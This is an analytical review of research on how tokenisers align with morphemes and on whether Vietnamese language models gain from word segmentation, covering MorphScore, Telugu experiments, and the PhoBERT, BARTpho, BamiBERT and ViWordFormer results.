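MorphScore measures how often a tokeniser's cuts fall on boundaries between morphemes. Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen first built it for 22 languages, and Arnett and colleagues later extended it to 70. They derived the correct boundaries from Universal Dependencies, a collection of corpora in which linguists have marked the grammar of each sentence and the dictionary form of each word. For example, a program compares "launched" with its dictionary form "launch", treats the longest stretch they share as the stem, and counts the remaining "ed" as a suffix. The program discards words of one morpheme, which have no boundary to find. It also discards irregular words, because otherwise Afrikaans "is", whose dictionary form is "wees", would be split into "i" and a stem "s".

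For a single word, let G be the set of positions where one morpheme ends and another begins, and T the set of positions where the tokeniser cuts. Then

precision = |G ∩ T| / |T|

recall = |G ∩ T| / |G|

"Books" has one boundary, after the fourth letter, so G = {4}. A tokeniser that produces "boo", "k" and "s" cuts after the third and fourth letters, so T = {3, 4}. One of its two cuts is correct, so its precision is 1/2, and it cuts at the only boundary, so its recall is 1. Splitting the word into five letters would also give a recall of 1, but a precision of 1/4. MorphScore averages these figures over all the words in the sample.

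A word that is a single token has no cuts, so its precision is undefined. The user can leave such words out or count them as perfect matches. Arnett and colleagues recommend leaving them out and giving frequent words more weight, because scores calculated this way predicted model performance slightly better.

### The study of 70 languages

Arnett and colleagues scored how well the tokenisers of the Llama 2, Llama 3, XGLM, Gemma 3 and BLOOM model families match morpheme boundaries. Average precision was low, at 0.23 for XGLM and between 0.11 and 0.13 for the others. Precision was unusually high in English, at 0.81 for XGLM. Llama 2 had the highest average recall, 0.56, probably because it cuts many words into very small pieces. In Georgian, for example, it cut at every morpheme boundary, but only about one cut in nine was correct.

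They then compared the scores with the models' published results on seven tasks. One of these, a test of whether a model prefers the correct verb form for a given subject, covered every language in the sample. Larger models do better, as do models with more training text in the language, so the analysis had to allow for both. It used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each task its own baseline:

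performance = β₀ + β₁(model size) + β₂(share of training data) + β₃(alignment) + u(task) + error

The term u(task) accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks, and β₃ shows whether alignment adds anything to the prediction. The variance explained was 2.4% with recall as the measure of alignment and 0.5% with precision. Better alignment was associated with slightly worse performance.

This doesn't mean that alignment does harm. A tokeniser built from little text in a language tends to split its words into many small pieces, which raises recall, and a model trained on little text in that language tends to perform badly. The regression includes the language's share of the training data, but this may not fully remove the effect, especially as the analysis used estimates for models whose developers did not publish that share. The significance tests also look unreliable. The test for precision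 gave a chi-squared value of −6.99, but a standard comparison of this kind, fitted by maximum likelihood, cannot give a negative value. The small share of variance explained is better evidence than the tests.

The sample contains no Vietnamese or Thai. Arnett and colleagues left out most isolating languages, including Chinese, because their words have too few prefixes and suffixes to supply examples. But the detailed results include scores for Mandarin, without explanation. Precision on Mandarin was 0.98 for BLOOM, 0.94 for Gemma 3, 0.90 for Llama 3, 0.31 for Llama 2 and 0.09 for XGLM. Mandarin is missing from the list of languages with at least 100 usable words, so these scores probably come from few words, perhaps with the plural ending 们. A tokeniser that gives each character its own token would automatically separate such an ending from the rest of the word. The scores are therefore very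 weak evidence of how well these tokenisers handle ordinary Chinese compounds.

### What the score would miss in Vietnamese

MorphScore would be uninformative for Vietnamese even with more annotated text. It tests for morpheme boundaries inside a written word, meaning the letters between two spaces, which in Vietnamese form a single syllable. "Học" (study) has no internal boundary, so the program would discard it, along with nearly every other syllable in the language.

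One could apply the same formula to whole dictionary words, spaces included. "Học sinh" (student) would then have one morpheme boundary, at the space, and every tokeniser that splits text at spaces would cut there. The score could still fall when a tokeniser breaks up syllables. The tokeniser that cut "Lập trình viên" (programmer) into "L", "ập", "trình", "vi" and "ên" made four cuts, two of them between morphemes, so its precision would be 1/2. Cutting "xà phòng" (soap) at the space would also lower the score, because the word is a single morpheme. But most large tokenisers probably have nearly all common syllables as whole tokens, so they would get almost identical, nearly perfect scores.

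Those scores would not measure the main difficulty, which is grouping the syllables into words. "Học sinh học sinh học" (students study biology) has five morphemes and five tokens, so it would get a perfect score however the model grouped them.

A measure based on words would not help much either, as long as tokenisers split at every space. The earlier sentence about Hanoi has seven spaces, four between words and three inside them. Any tokeniser with one token per syllable cuts at all seven, so its precision for word boundaries is 4/7 and its recall is 1. These numbers come from Vietnamese spelling, and could differ only for tokenisers that can merge across spaces. But MorphScore's recommended settings leave out any word that is a single token, so a tokeniser that kept "học sinh" whole would get no credit for it.

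### Telugu: algorithm or alignment

The 70-language study compared models that differ in many ways besides their tokenisers. In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) trained their own models in Telugu, Hindi and English, changing only the tokeniser. Telugu, a language of southern India, builds long words by adding suffixes, so it should be a good language for testing whether matching tokens to morphemes helps.

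Vemula and colleagues compared BPE with Unigram, another common way to build a vocabulary. Unlike BPE, Unigram starts from a large set of candidate pieces, estimates a probability for each, and repeatedly removes those that contribute least to predicting the corpus. To cut a word, it chooses the split whose pieces t₁ to tₙ have the highest combined probability, p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ). They trained each type of tokeniser on plain text, on text split by Morfessor, a program that identifies likely morphemes statistically, and on text split by a Telugu morphological analyser. This let them vary how closely tokens matched morphemes while keeping the algorithm the same.

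The models were small encoders with 8.5 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings. The table gives results for Telugu with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Alignment is the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Performance is the average over all the Telugu tasks.

| Algorithm | Text split beforehand by | Alignment | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | nothing | 0.27 | 65.8 |
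| BPE | Morfessor | 0.29 | 67.3 |
| BPE | analyser | 0.52 | 65.6 |
| Unigram | nothing | 0.42 | 77.3 |
| Unigram | Morfessor | 0.38 | 75.6 |
| Unigram | analyser | 0.79 | 74.3 |

Changing from BPE to Unigram raised performance by about 8 to 12 points. Splitting the text with the analyser roughly doubled both algorithms' alignment with morphemes, but the tokenisers that used it had the lowest performance in each group. With a vocabulary of 8,192, however, the analyser raised performance by 1.3 points for BPE and 0.6 for Unigram.

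After Vemula and colleagues controlled for the algorithm and the method of splitting, alignment with morphemes predicted performance only on tasks about sentence structure: labelling parts of speech, finding names and parsing. On these tasks, a 0.1 increase in the alignment score went with a gain of about 1.3 points. Vemula and colleagues describe this estimate, which comes from 18 tokenisers, as exploratory. Telugu suffixes mark grammatical relations such as case, so isolating them could plausibly help a parser. Vietnamese has no such endings, so it may not get even this limited benefit.

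Some of Unigram's advantage may reflect a failure in training the BPE models. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, all nine combinations of BPE vocabulary and splitting method had an accuracy of exactly 47.63%. Models that had learned the task would be very unlikely to have identical scores, so the BPE models were probably giving the same answer every time. Vemula and colleagues could not explain Unigram's advantage by the number of tokens a text needed or by how evenly the tokeniser used its vocabulary.

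One of their examples shows another limit of MorphScore. The Telugu word "ārthikābhivṛddhiki" means "to economic development", and the reference data mark only one boundary, before the suffix "ki". Plain Unigram also cut after "ārthika" (economic), where the two halves of the compound meet, but this counted as an error. Most Vietnamese words of more than one syllable are compounds, so a score that ignores boundaries inside compounds would miss much of Vietnamese word formation.

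### Testing 29 properties of tokenisers

Alignment is only one of many properties that researchers have proposed as signs of a good tokeniser. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested 29 measures on 159 models in nine languages. Arnett took part in this study too, so it is not fully independent of the 70-language one. Its design is stronger, though, because it compares models within three sets, and within the first two the models differ only in their tokenisers:

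| Set | Models | Parameters | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | 14 | about 1 billion | English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian, Farsi |
| TIMTC | 45 | 350 million | English |
| VISTA | 100 | 130 or 350 million | English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic, Vietnamese |

Lopardo and colleagues trained a separate VISTA model for each combination of language, size and tokeniser. They used BPE and Unigram, with vocabularies from 8,192 to 114,688 tokens.

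The choice of tokeniser did affect performance, with average scores differing by up to 5 percentage points within the TIMTC set. But none of the 29 measures reliably predicted which tokeniser would do better. The strongest overall correlation, with the number of tokens that begin with a space, was only 0.27. For MorphScore, the correlations were −0.16 with precision and −0.14 with recall. Both weakened to −0.10 when Lopardo and colleagues removed tasks on which most models were guessing. No measure explained more than 1.5% of the variance beyond what model size explained, and combining two measures helped little.

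They also tested a new measure that needs no annotated morphemes. For a token w it is

U(w) = min PMI + λ · min(H_left, H_right)

The first term is the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) between any two neighbouring characters inside the token. PMI is high when two characters occur together more often than chance would predict. H_left and H_right measure how varied the characters just before and after the token are, which matters because many different characters can follow a complete unit. The constant λ balances the two terms. In the TokSuite models, the average of U over the vocabulary had a correlation of −0.85 with English performance, which is strong but in the opposite direction from the one expected. In the VISTA models, no language showed a significant correlation. For Vietnamese, U has the same limitation as MorphScore. The tokens it scores are syllables or fragments, so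 it cannot show whether "học" and "sinh" belong together.

The larger VISTA models allow a direct comparison of tokenisers in Thai and Vietnamese. The figures are average scores in per cent. The two languages had different tests, so scores cannot be compared across columns.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 8,192 | 30.2 | 23.2 |
| BPE | 98,304 | 29.5 | 26.5 |
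| Unigram | 8,192 | 30.5 | 26.5 |
| Unigram | 98,304 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Guessing | – | 26.4 | 23.6 |

In Thai, the smaller vocabulary did better with both algorithms, while in Vietnamese the larger one did. Neither pattern is reliable. About half the gap between the best and worst Thai models comes from a single test of physical common sense, which appears to have only 100 questions. The Vietnamese BPE model with the small vocabulary scored no better than guessing, and slightly below its 130-million-parameter counterpart, so its training may have failed. The other Vietnamese models scored within half a point of one another. Neither language shows any sign of the large advantage that Unigram had in Telugu, but all these models are weak, and stronger ones might show differences.

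Lopardo and colleagues could not calculate MorphScore for Vietnamese because there was too little annotated data. No published result therefore shows whether morpheme alignment affects how well a Vietnamese model performs.

### Similar scores from very different tokens

One of the TokSuite models processes text as single bytes, so none of its tokens is a whole morpheme unless the morpheme is one letter long. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two English sentences, it scored 83.7%, while the other thirteen models scored between 78.7% and 84.5%. On the equivalent test in Turkish, which relies heavily on suffixes, it scored 83.1%, against 80.3% to 84.4% for the others. In the Telugu experiments, models that process single characters also scored close to those with plain BPE, averaging within half a point of them at every vocabulary size.

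A model that reads bytes has to combine information from several positions to identify a Turkish suffix, and its layers can do this however the tokeniser splits the text. A model can therefore perform well with badly aligned tokens, because it may rebuild the units that its tokeniser broke, or manage without them. Two Vietnamese models could answer the same questions correctly even if only one of them had a single representation of "học sinh". Researchers cannot distinguish between these cases using benchmark scores, but they might be able to by examining hidden states.

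## Vietnamese models trained on syllables and on words

Written Vietnamese does not mark word boundaries, so some developers of Vietnamese language models run a program that marks the words before training, which allows "học sinh" (student) to be a single token. Others train on ordinary text, where no token is longer than a syllable. Marking the words should give a clear advantage if a model needs words as its units and cannot form them from syllables. The published comparisons mostly show small differences, and they don't all favour the same method.

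### How accurately programs find the words

The most widely used segmenter in this work is RDRsegmenter, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in *A Fast and Accurate Vietnamese Word Segmenter*. It first divides text by always taking the longest run of syllables found in a word list, then corrects the result with learned rules. In their example, "thuế thu nhập cá nhân" (personal income tax), the first step finds "thu nhập" (income) and "cá nhân" (individual) but leaves "thuế" (tax) by itself, although "thuế thu nhập" is one word in the hand-segmented corpus. A learned rule corrects this by marking a syllable between "thuế" and "nhập" as the continuation of a word.

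The training program found such rules by comparing the starting method's output with 75,000 hand-segmented sentences. It added a rule only if the rule corrected at least two more errors than it left wrong, and it ended with 1,447 rules. On 2,120 test sentences, RDRsegmenter had 97.46% precision, 98.35% recall and an F1 score of 97.90%. The sentences averaged about 31 words, so RDRsegmenter missed roughly one word for every two sentences.

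More recent programs are not much better. *FreeTxt-Vi* (Nguyen Huy, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores between 97.5% and 98.3% for Vietnamese segmenters. It gives 97.9% for RDRsegmenter and 97.8% for VnCoreNLP, a toolkit that uses RDRsegmenter to find words, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. It also gives 89.4% for GPT-2's tokeniser, which is hard to believe, since that tokeniser cannot produce "thủ đô" (capital) or any other two-syllable word as one piece.

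Even a few segmentation errors can affect a program that relies on the segmenter. *A Feature-Rich Vietnamese Named-Entity Recognition Model* (2018) describes an older kind of system for finding names, built on hand-designed features. The system's F1 score was 90.03% with hand-marked words and 86.97% with words marked automatically by RDRsegmenter, which was still higher than its score with plain syllables.

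### PhoBERT

PhoBERT is an encoder like BERT, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. Nguyen and Nguyen (2020) trained it on 20 GB of Vietnamese text, about 19 GB from news sites and 1 GB from Wikipedia. They first ran RDRsegmenter on all the text to join the syllables of each word with underscores. "Tôi là một nghiên cứu viên" (I am a researcher) became "Tôi là một nghiên_cứu_viên", which has four words instead of six separate syllables.

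They then applied BPE to the result, with a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. BPE does not merge across spaces, but it treats an underscore as an ordinary character, so it can now merge across syllables within a word. A frequent word such as "nghiên_cứu" (research) can become one token, while rarer words are still split into several. The corpus contained about 3 billion words, or about 4 billion syllables. Nguyen and Nguyen's figures for sentences and tokens per sentence imply about 3.5 billion tokens, so the average token was longer than a syllable but shorter than a word.

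If the segmenter groups "học sinh học sinh học" (students study biology) correctly, the model receives "học_sinh", "học" and "sinh_học", and its layers no longer have to work out the grouping. The segmenter can use neighbouring syllables to decide, unlike a tokeniser that merges frequent pairs across spaces. But "học_sinh" and "học" are now separate vocabulary entries with unrelated starting vectors, so the model can learn that their meanings are connected only from context. The separation helps with "xà_phòng" (soap), because the model does not have to set aside the everyday meaning of "phòng" (room).

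Nguyen and Nguyen argued that earlier models did not distinguish syllables from words, and so might do worse on tasks that label words. They presented this as an intuition and did not train a syllable version of PhoBERT to test it. Instead, they compared PhoBERT with XLM-R, a multilingual encoder trained on 137 GB of unsegmented Vietnamese text, about seven times the size of PhoBERT's training data.

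PhoBERT scored higher than XLM-R on all four tasks. On labelling parts of speech, the large version of PhoBERT scored 96.8% and the large version of XLM-R 96.3%. Their F1 scores on finding names were 94.7% and 92.8%. PhoBERT also led by about two points on parsing. The fourth task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The large versions scored 80.0% and 79.7% on this task, though PhoBERT's smaller version led XLM-R's by 3.1 points.

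This comparison can't separate the effect of word boundaries from the effect of training on one language. PhoBERT also had some help from human annotators, because the datasets for part-of-speech tagging, parsing and named-entity recognition came with word boundaries marked by hand, and its input included them. XLM-R received plain syllables, and Nguyen and Nguyen used the boundaries only to choose which positions to take its predictions from.

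The advantage almost disappeared on another task. Dao, Truong and Nguyen tested both encoders on requests about flights in *Intent Detection and Slot Filling for Vietnamese* (2021). A system had to identify what the speaker wanted and pick out details such as the departure airport. Their best system got every part right in 86.25% of sentences with PhoBERT and 86.17% with XLM-R, a difference that was not significant. They think this is probably because the requests all came from one specialised domain and were of medium length, averaging 15 words.

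### BARTpho in two versions

*BARTpho* (Tran, Le and Nguyen, 2021), published a year after PhoBERT, provides a fairer test. It compares two models trained on the same 20 GB of text, one on syllables and the other on segmented words. Each model has a 12-layer encoder that reads a text and a 12-layer decoder that writes one. The models learn to restore text after a program hides stretches of it and shuffles its sentences. Both went through the corpus 15 times with the same learning rate and batch size.

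The table compares the two versions on summarising news articles and on restoring capitals and punctuation to lower-case text. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single items, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence the two texts share. Tran and colleagues removed the underscores before scoring, so both versions are scored on the same units.

| Test | Syllable version | Word version |
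|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | 60.41 | 60.51 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-2 | 29.20 | 29.65 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 39.22 | 39.75 |
| Capitals, F1 | 91.98 | 92.41 |
| Punctuation, F1 | 79.09 | 79.29 |

The word version scored higher on every line, but never by more than about half a point. Two annotators also compared summaries of 100 articles without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the word version's summary for 42 articles, the syllable version's for 37, and the multilingual model mBART's for 21. The 42 to 37 split could easily be due to chance. Tran and colleagues report significance tests against mBART but not between their own two versions.

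The word version also had a larger vocabulary than the syllable version (64,000 tokens against 40,000) and more parameters (about 420 million against about 396 million). The syllable version used the tokeniser from XLM-R, which was not built specifically for Vietnamese. But only the syllable version started from the weights of mBART, which had already been trained on 137 GB of Vietnamese.

Even if the models were the same size, the word version would benefit indirectly from human knowledge that is not in the raw text, because RDRsegmenter contains a word list and rules learned from hand-segmented sentences. This could help with restoring capitals, for example, since a segmenter that recognises "hà_nội" (Hanoi) in lower-case text gives the model a good clue that both syllables need a capital. A small gain for the word version may therefore come from the added information and not from having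 words as units.

### Smaller models on the same data

*COVID-19 Named Entity Recognition for Vietnamese* (Truong, Dao and Nguyen, 2021) compared syllables and words as input to a recurrent network, which reads a text one item after another. The dataset, PhoNER, has about 10,000 sentences from news reports, with names, places, symptoms and other details marked. The network used pretrained syllable or word vectors. Averaged over five runs, segmenting the text into words raised the F1 score from 90.6% to 91.0%. The macro average, which gives each type of detail equal weight, rose from 85.8% to 87.5%.

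Nearly two-thirds of the rise in the macro average came from one small category, flight numbers and vehicle plates, which are not compounds. F1 for locations, by far the largest category, fell from 91.5% to 91.1%. F1 for organisations rose by 2.3 points, which fits better with the idea that word boundaries help a model identify where a name begins and ends.

Two years later, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Is word segmentation necessary for Vietnamese sentiment classification?*, trained five small language models on the same 10 GB of text. One model was trained on unsegmented text, and the other four on text that different segmenters had split into words. Each model had about 20 million parameters and a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, and used S4, a design that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The researchers then trained each model further on labelled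 examples (fine-tuning) and averaged the results of 100 runs.

All four segmented models beat the unsegmented one on both test sets. On product and technology reviews, the unsegmented model scored 67.4% and the others between 67.9% and 68.5%. On student feedback, it scored 90.9% and the others between 91.4% and 91.6%. These averages are precise because they cover 100 fine-tuning runs, but only one model of each kind was pre-trained. Giving every model a vocabulary of 64,000 entries may also have favoured the segmented models, which could fill it with words, while the unsegmented model had little use for so many entries.

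The results in *Vietnamese Words Are Not Constructed from Syllables* (2025) mostly point the other way. Ngan Luu-Thuy Nguyen, who also co-wrote the 2023 study, and her colleagues trained four small architectures with and without word segmentation: a six-layer transformer, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and TextCNN, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. They tested all four on six classification tasks, and all but TextCNN on two tasks that required labelling parts of a sentence. The table shows macro F1 scores in per cent.

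| Task | All models, unsegmented | All models, segmented | Transformer, unsegmented | Transformer, segmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student feedback, topic | 71.85 | 70.49 | 76.22 | 75.39 |
| Student feedback, sentiment | 69.37 | 68.19 | 75.12 | 72.85 |
| Toxic comments | 66.67 | 66.80 | 67.30 | 67.54 |
| Constructive comments | 77.08 | 74.05 | 78.32 | 78.86 |
| Hate speech (ViHSD) | 58.54 | 58.40 | 60.22 | 60.69 |
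| Customer complaints | 86.06 | 83.37 | 86.33 | 85.79 |
| Hateful passages (ViHOS) | 78.41 | 79.52 | 78.39 | 80.15 |
| Names and details (PhoNER) | 82.54 | 81.20 | 83.37 | 81.55 |

(For ViHSD, the averages here come from the individual scores, because the published averages of 59.01 and 58.94 do not match them.)

On average, the models did better without segmentation on six of the eight tasks. But each model had only one training run, and a single odd result can change which average is higher. On constructive comments, segmentation lowered TextCNN's score from 75.19 to 61.02. Excluding TextCNN, the segmented models averaged 0.7 points higher on that task. For the transformer, the architecture closest to current language models, segmentation helped on four tasks and hurt on four.

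Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that segmentation is not crucial, and the table supports this. They also take the results as evidence for the linguistic view that each Vietnamese syllable is a word. That does not follow, because a model that receives syllables may still combine them into larger units.

The 2025 results contradict the earlier ones on the same two datasets, PhoNER and student feedback. One possible reason is the amount of training text. The models of 2021 and 2023 used vectors or layers trained on large corpora, while those of 2025 apparently learned only from the few thousand sentences of each task. Joining syllables into words makes every item rarer. A model trained on "sinh viên" (university student) and "giáo viên" (teacher) as separate syllables can apply what it learned about "viên" to "nhân viên" (employee), which it can't do if each word is a single unit. With enough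 text, this wouldn't matter for most common words, because they would appear often enough to be learned whole. Another possible reason is that the 2025 experiments converted everything to lower case, which removes a useful clue to names. No one seems to have tested these explanations separately.

### BamiBERT and the return to raw text

*BamiBERT* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, July 2026) presented an encoder that needs no segmenter. Its first author, Dat Quoc Nguyen, had also led the work on RDRsegmenter and PhoBERT. The change was meant to address two practical limits of PhoBERT, which depends on an outside program to prepare its input and can handle only 256 tokens at a time. BamiBERT takes raw text and up to 2,048 tokens. Its vocabulary has only 20,481 token types but is large enough to hold all the common Vietnamese syllables.

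BamiBERT scored best among five encoders of similar design on 11 of 15 measures across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on ViNLI, an inference test, was 81.0%, compared with 78.0% for PhoBERT. Its F1 score on PhoNER was 94.9%, compared with 94.2% for PhoBERT. PhoBERT was slightly more accurate at classifying the sentiment of student feedback, at 94.1% compared with 93.9%.

These results can't be attributed to raw text. BamiBERT was trained on 129 GB, more than six times as much as PhoBERT, and had a different tokeniser and a longer context. The longer context probably made little difference at test time, since most of the benchmarks consist of sentences or short reviews. Nine of PhoBERT's 15 scores also came from earlier papers, where the fine-tuning may have differed. The other encoders' results show that segmentation and quantity of data explain little by themselves. ViDeBERTa, which was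 trained on 138 GB and takes segmented text, was last on 14 of the 15 measures and scored 61.1% on ViNLI.

A later version of PhoBERT, PhoBERT-base-v2, allows a closer comparison with BamiBERT. Nguyen and Nguyen's model card lists its training data as the original 20 GB plus 120 GB of web text, slightly more than BamiBERT had. It still requires segmented input. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested both models on the eight benchmarks in *GoiBERT*, averaging three fine-tuning runs. The last column gives BamiBERT's lowest and highest scores over those runs. All scores are forms of F1, in per cent.

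| Task | PhoBERT-v2 (words) | BamiBERT (raw text) | BamiBERT, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (ViNLI) | 78.87 | 80.18 | 80.04–80.33 |
| Spam reviews | 77.86 | 77.55 | 75.58–78.62 |
| Names and details (PhoNER) | 95.44 | 94.32 | 94.24–94.39 |
| Restaurant reviews | 74.12 | 73.53 | 72.36–74.15 |
| Hotel reviews | 72.35 | 73.94 | 73.82–74.06 |
| Student feedback, topic | 79.68 | 78.88 | 78.18–79.80 |
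| Student feedback, sentiment | 83.34 | 82.36 | 81.61–83.03 |
| Smartphone reviews | 84.05 | 84.41 | 84.11–84.64 |
| Average | 80.71 | 80.65 | – |

With similar amounts of data, the two models perform about equally, so much of BamiBERT's lead over the original PhoBERT probably came from its larger corpus. Single runs are also weak evidence. On spam reviews, the same pre-trained model's score varied by three points when only the random seed changed, which is more than almost all the differences in the 2025 comparison.

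Of PhoBERT-v2's leads that clearly exceed this variation, the largest is on PhoNER. Tran and colleagues point out that PhoBERT's segmenter gives it word boundaries, which often coincide with the boundaries of names. This is consistent with the gain for organisations in the 2021 experiment. BamiBERT leads by about as much on inference, but there is no obvious reason for raw text to help there, and the lead may come from another difference in training. PhoBERT's segmentation step also standardises the placement of tone marks, so word boundaries are not the only difference even between these two models.

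### What equal scores leave open

The results are good evidence that a Vietnamese model can do well without being given word boundaries. As with morpheme alignment, though, good scores do not show whether the layers combine syllables into words or the model does well without this step. Training on raw text gives a model practice in recognising which syllables belong together. If the training program hides "đô" in "thủ đô" (capital), for instance, "thủ" is a strong clue to the missing syllable.

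Many of the benchmarks would not show whether the model joins such syllables into one unit. In their 2023 experiments on student feedback, Nguyen and Nguyen also tested a support vector machine, a simple classifier that here used only single syllables, pairs and triples. Without segmentation it scored 89.2%, less than two points below their unsegmented language model. This classifier treats "sinh viên" (student) like any other pair of neighbouring syllables, including pairs that span two words, so a model can score well on this task without identifying words.

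The sizes of PhoBERT-v2 and BamiBERT give slight evidence of how a model trained on syllables handles words. Tran and colleagues count 85.1 million parameters in the layers of each model. PhoBERT-v2's table of starting vectors adds 49.4 million, mainly because it needs entries for tens of thousands of words and word pieces, while BamiBERT's adds 17.3 million. BamiBERT therefore matches PhoBERT-v2 with far fewer stored vectors and no larger layers. Its layers may combine "học" and "sinh" into something like the vector that PhoBERT-v2 looks up for "học_sinh", or they may answer the same questions from the separate syllables.

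## Models given or taught the boundaries of Vietnamese words

Two groups of researchers have tried to help Vietnamese models join syllables into words by changing attention so that syllables of the same word exchange more information than syllables of different words. ViWordFormer, which Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen proposed in 2025 alongside their comparison of segmented and unsegmented text, has to learn which neighbouring syllables belong together. HuTieuBERT, which Dinh, Vo and colleagues presented in July 2026, gets the word boundaries from a segmenter.

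### How ViWordFormer links neighbouring syllables

ViWordFormer is a six-layer transformer that takes unsegmented text. Its design is based on Giáp's view that every syllable is a word and that compounds, idioms and set phrases are phrasal lexemes. Ordinary attention can connect any two syllables, so ViWordFormer uses an additional score to weaken connections between different phrasal lexemes.

For neighbouring syllables with vectors wᵢ and wⱼ, the model computes

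r(i, j) = wᵢ W wⱼᵀ

where W is a matrix that it learns in training. It then divides a probability of 1 between the left and right neighbours of each syllable. The right neighbour's share is

p(i, i+1) = exp r(i, i+1) / [exp r(i, i−1) + exp r(i, i+1)]

The link L between two neighbours combines the probabilities from both sides. The score P for a longer span is the product of all the links inside it:

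L(i) = √[p(i, i+1) × p(i+1, i)]

P(i, j) = L(i) × L(i+1) × … × L(j−1)

If r in "học sinh đọc" (students read) is 2 from "sinh" to "học" and 0 from "sinh" to "đọc", the probabilities for "sinh" are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 for "học" and 0.119 for "đọc". Each outer syllable has only one neighbour, so its probability for that neighbour is 1. The link between "học" and "sinh" is √(1 × 0.881) = 0.939, and the link between "sinh" and "đọc" is √(0.119 × 1) = 0.345. The score for the span from "học" to "đọc" is 0.939 × 0.345 = 0.324.

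The model multiplies each ordinary attention weight by the score for the same two positions. The table shows this calculation for "sinh", using invented attention weights and a score of 1 for a syllable paired with itself.

| Attention from "sinh" to | học | sinh | đọc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score P | 0.939 | 1 | 0.345 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Before the multiplication, "đọc" has a larger weight than "học". Afterwards, "học" has twice the weight of "đọc", and "sinh" draws mainly on its own word.

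These formulas favour pairs of syllables over longer spans. The middle syllable of three must split its probability between two neighbours, so the score for a three-syllable span can't exceed √(½ × ½) = 0.5 in any one layer. For four syllables the limit is 0.25. However much it is trained, the model therefore can't link the ends of "nghiên cứu viên" (researcher) as tightly in its first layer as the two halves of "học sinh".

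*Tree Transformer* (Wang, Lee and Chen, 2019) had already used nearly the same formulas in an English model designed to discover the phrase structure of sentences. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen do not cite it. The paper explains that the two neighbours have to compete for probability because, without that restriction, the model linked all the words together and attention was as unrestricted as before.

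ViWordFormer loosens the restriction in deeper layers through what its designers call the co-text module. If P̂ is the score that layer l computes by itself, the score it uses is

Pₗ = Pₗ₋₁ + (1 − Pₗ₋₁) × P̂ₗ

Scores can therefore only rise from layer to layer. If every layer computed 0.345 for "sinh" and "đọc", the score would be 0.345 in the first layer, 0.571 in the second and 0.92 in the sixth, leaving almost no barrier between the two words.

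### Results with and without the co-text module

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen tested ViWordFormer on the eight tasks from their segmentation experiments. The table shows macro F1 scores, in per cent, for ViWordFormer and a plain transformer of the same depth and width, both given unsegmented text.

| Task | Plain transformer | ViWordFormer | ViWordFormer without co-text module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student feedback, topic | 76.22 | 77.37 | 75.60 |
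| Student feedback, sentiment | 75.12 | 76.92 | 76.53 |
| Toxic comments | 67.30 | 64.38 | 62.22 |
| Constructive comments | 78.32 | 78.07 | 76.01 |
| Hate speech (ViHSD) | 60.22 | 63.68 | 59.87 |
| Customer complaints | 86.33 | 88.70 | 86.33 |
| Hateful passages (ViHOS) | 78.39 | 79.22 | 78.00 |
| Names and details (PhoNER) | 83.37 | 84.61 | 62.91 |

ViWordFormer beat the plain transformer on six of the eight tasks, by between 0.8 and 3.5 points, and lost by 2.9 points on toxic comments. A plain transformer with segmented text scored higher than ViWordFormer on three tasks (toxic comments, constructive comments and ViHOS). The plain models had one training run each, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

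Without the co-text module, ViWordFormer scored below the plain transformer on six tasks and tied with it on one. The neighbour scores alone therefore seem to lower performance. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen argue that the module preserves information about small phrases, which deeper layers need to build larger ones. A simpler explanation is that it lets distant syllables attend to each other again. Without it, every layer strongly reduces attention to anything more than a syllable or two away.

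The drop on PhoNER from 84.61 to 62.91 fits this explanation, because PhoNER's labels often depend on distant words. For example, the annotation rules of Truong and colleagues count a job title as an occupation only if it belongs to a particular patient or contact in the text. A failed training run could also cause such a large drop.

The researchers did not report testing a model that favours nearby syllables without learning which ones belong together. They would also need this test to show that the learned links matter. If such a model did equally well, the gains would have little to do with words.

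### What the attention maps show

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen also plotted the attention weights in each layer for one sentence about a worsening case of "tâm thần phân liệt thể hoang tưởng" (paranoid schizophrenia). In the first two layers, the strongest weights joined pairs such as "tâm thần" (mental) and "hoang tưởng" (paranoid). In the third layer, they joined longer phrases, such as "ngày càng nặng" (progressively worsens), and in the last three layers the weights spread over most of the sentence.

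Much of this pattern follows from the formulas. The maps show attention after multiplication by P. If a model had learned nothing and divided every probability equally, its first layer would have scores of 0.5 for immediate neighbours, 0.25 for syllables two apart and 0.125 for syllables three apart. The co-text formula would then raise the scores in each layer, so the map would start as a narrow band around the diagonal and widen with depth. Wang and colleagues found that almost all the links in the top few layers of their English model were close to 1.

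The choice of pairs is better evidence of learning, since the formulas don't favour "tâm thần" over "thần phân". But Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen count the pair "liệt thể" as a success, translating it as "paralysis". In this sentence, the model has joined "liệt", the end of "phân liệt" (split), to "thể" (type), the start of "thể hoang tưởng" (paranoid type).

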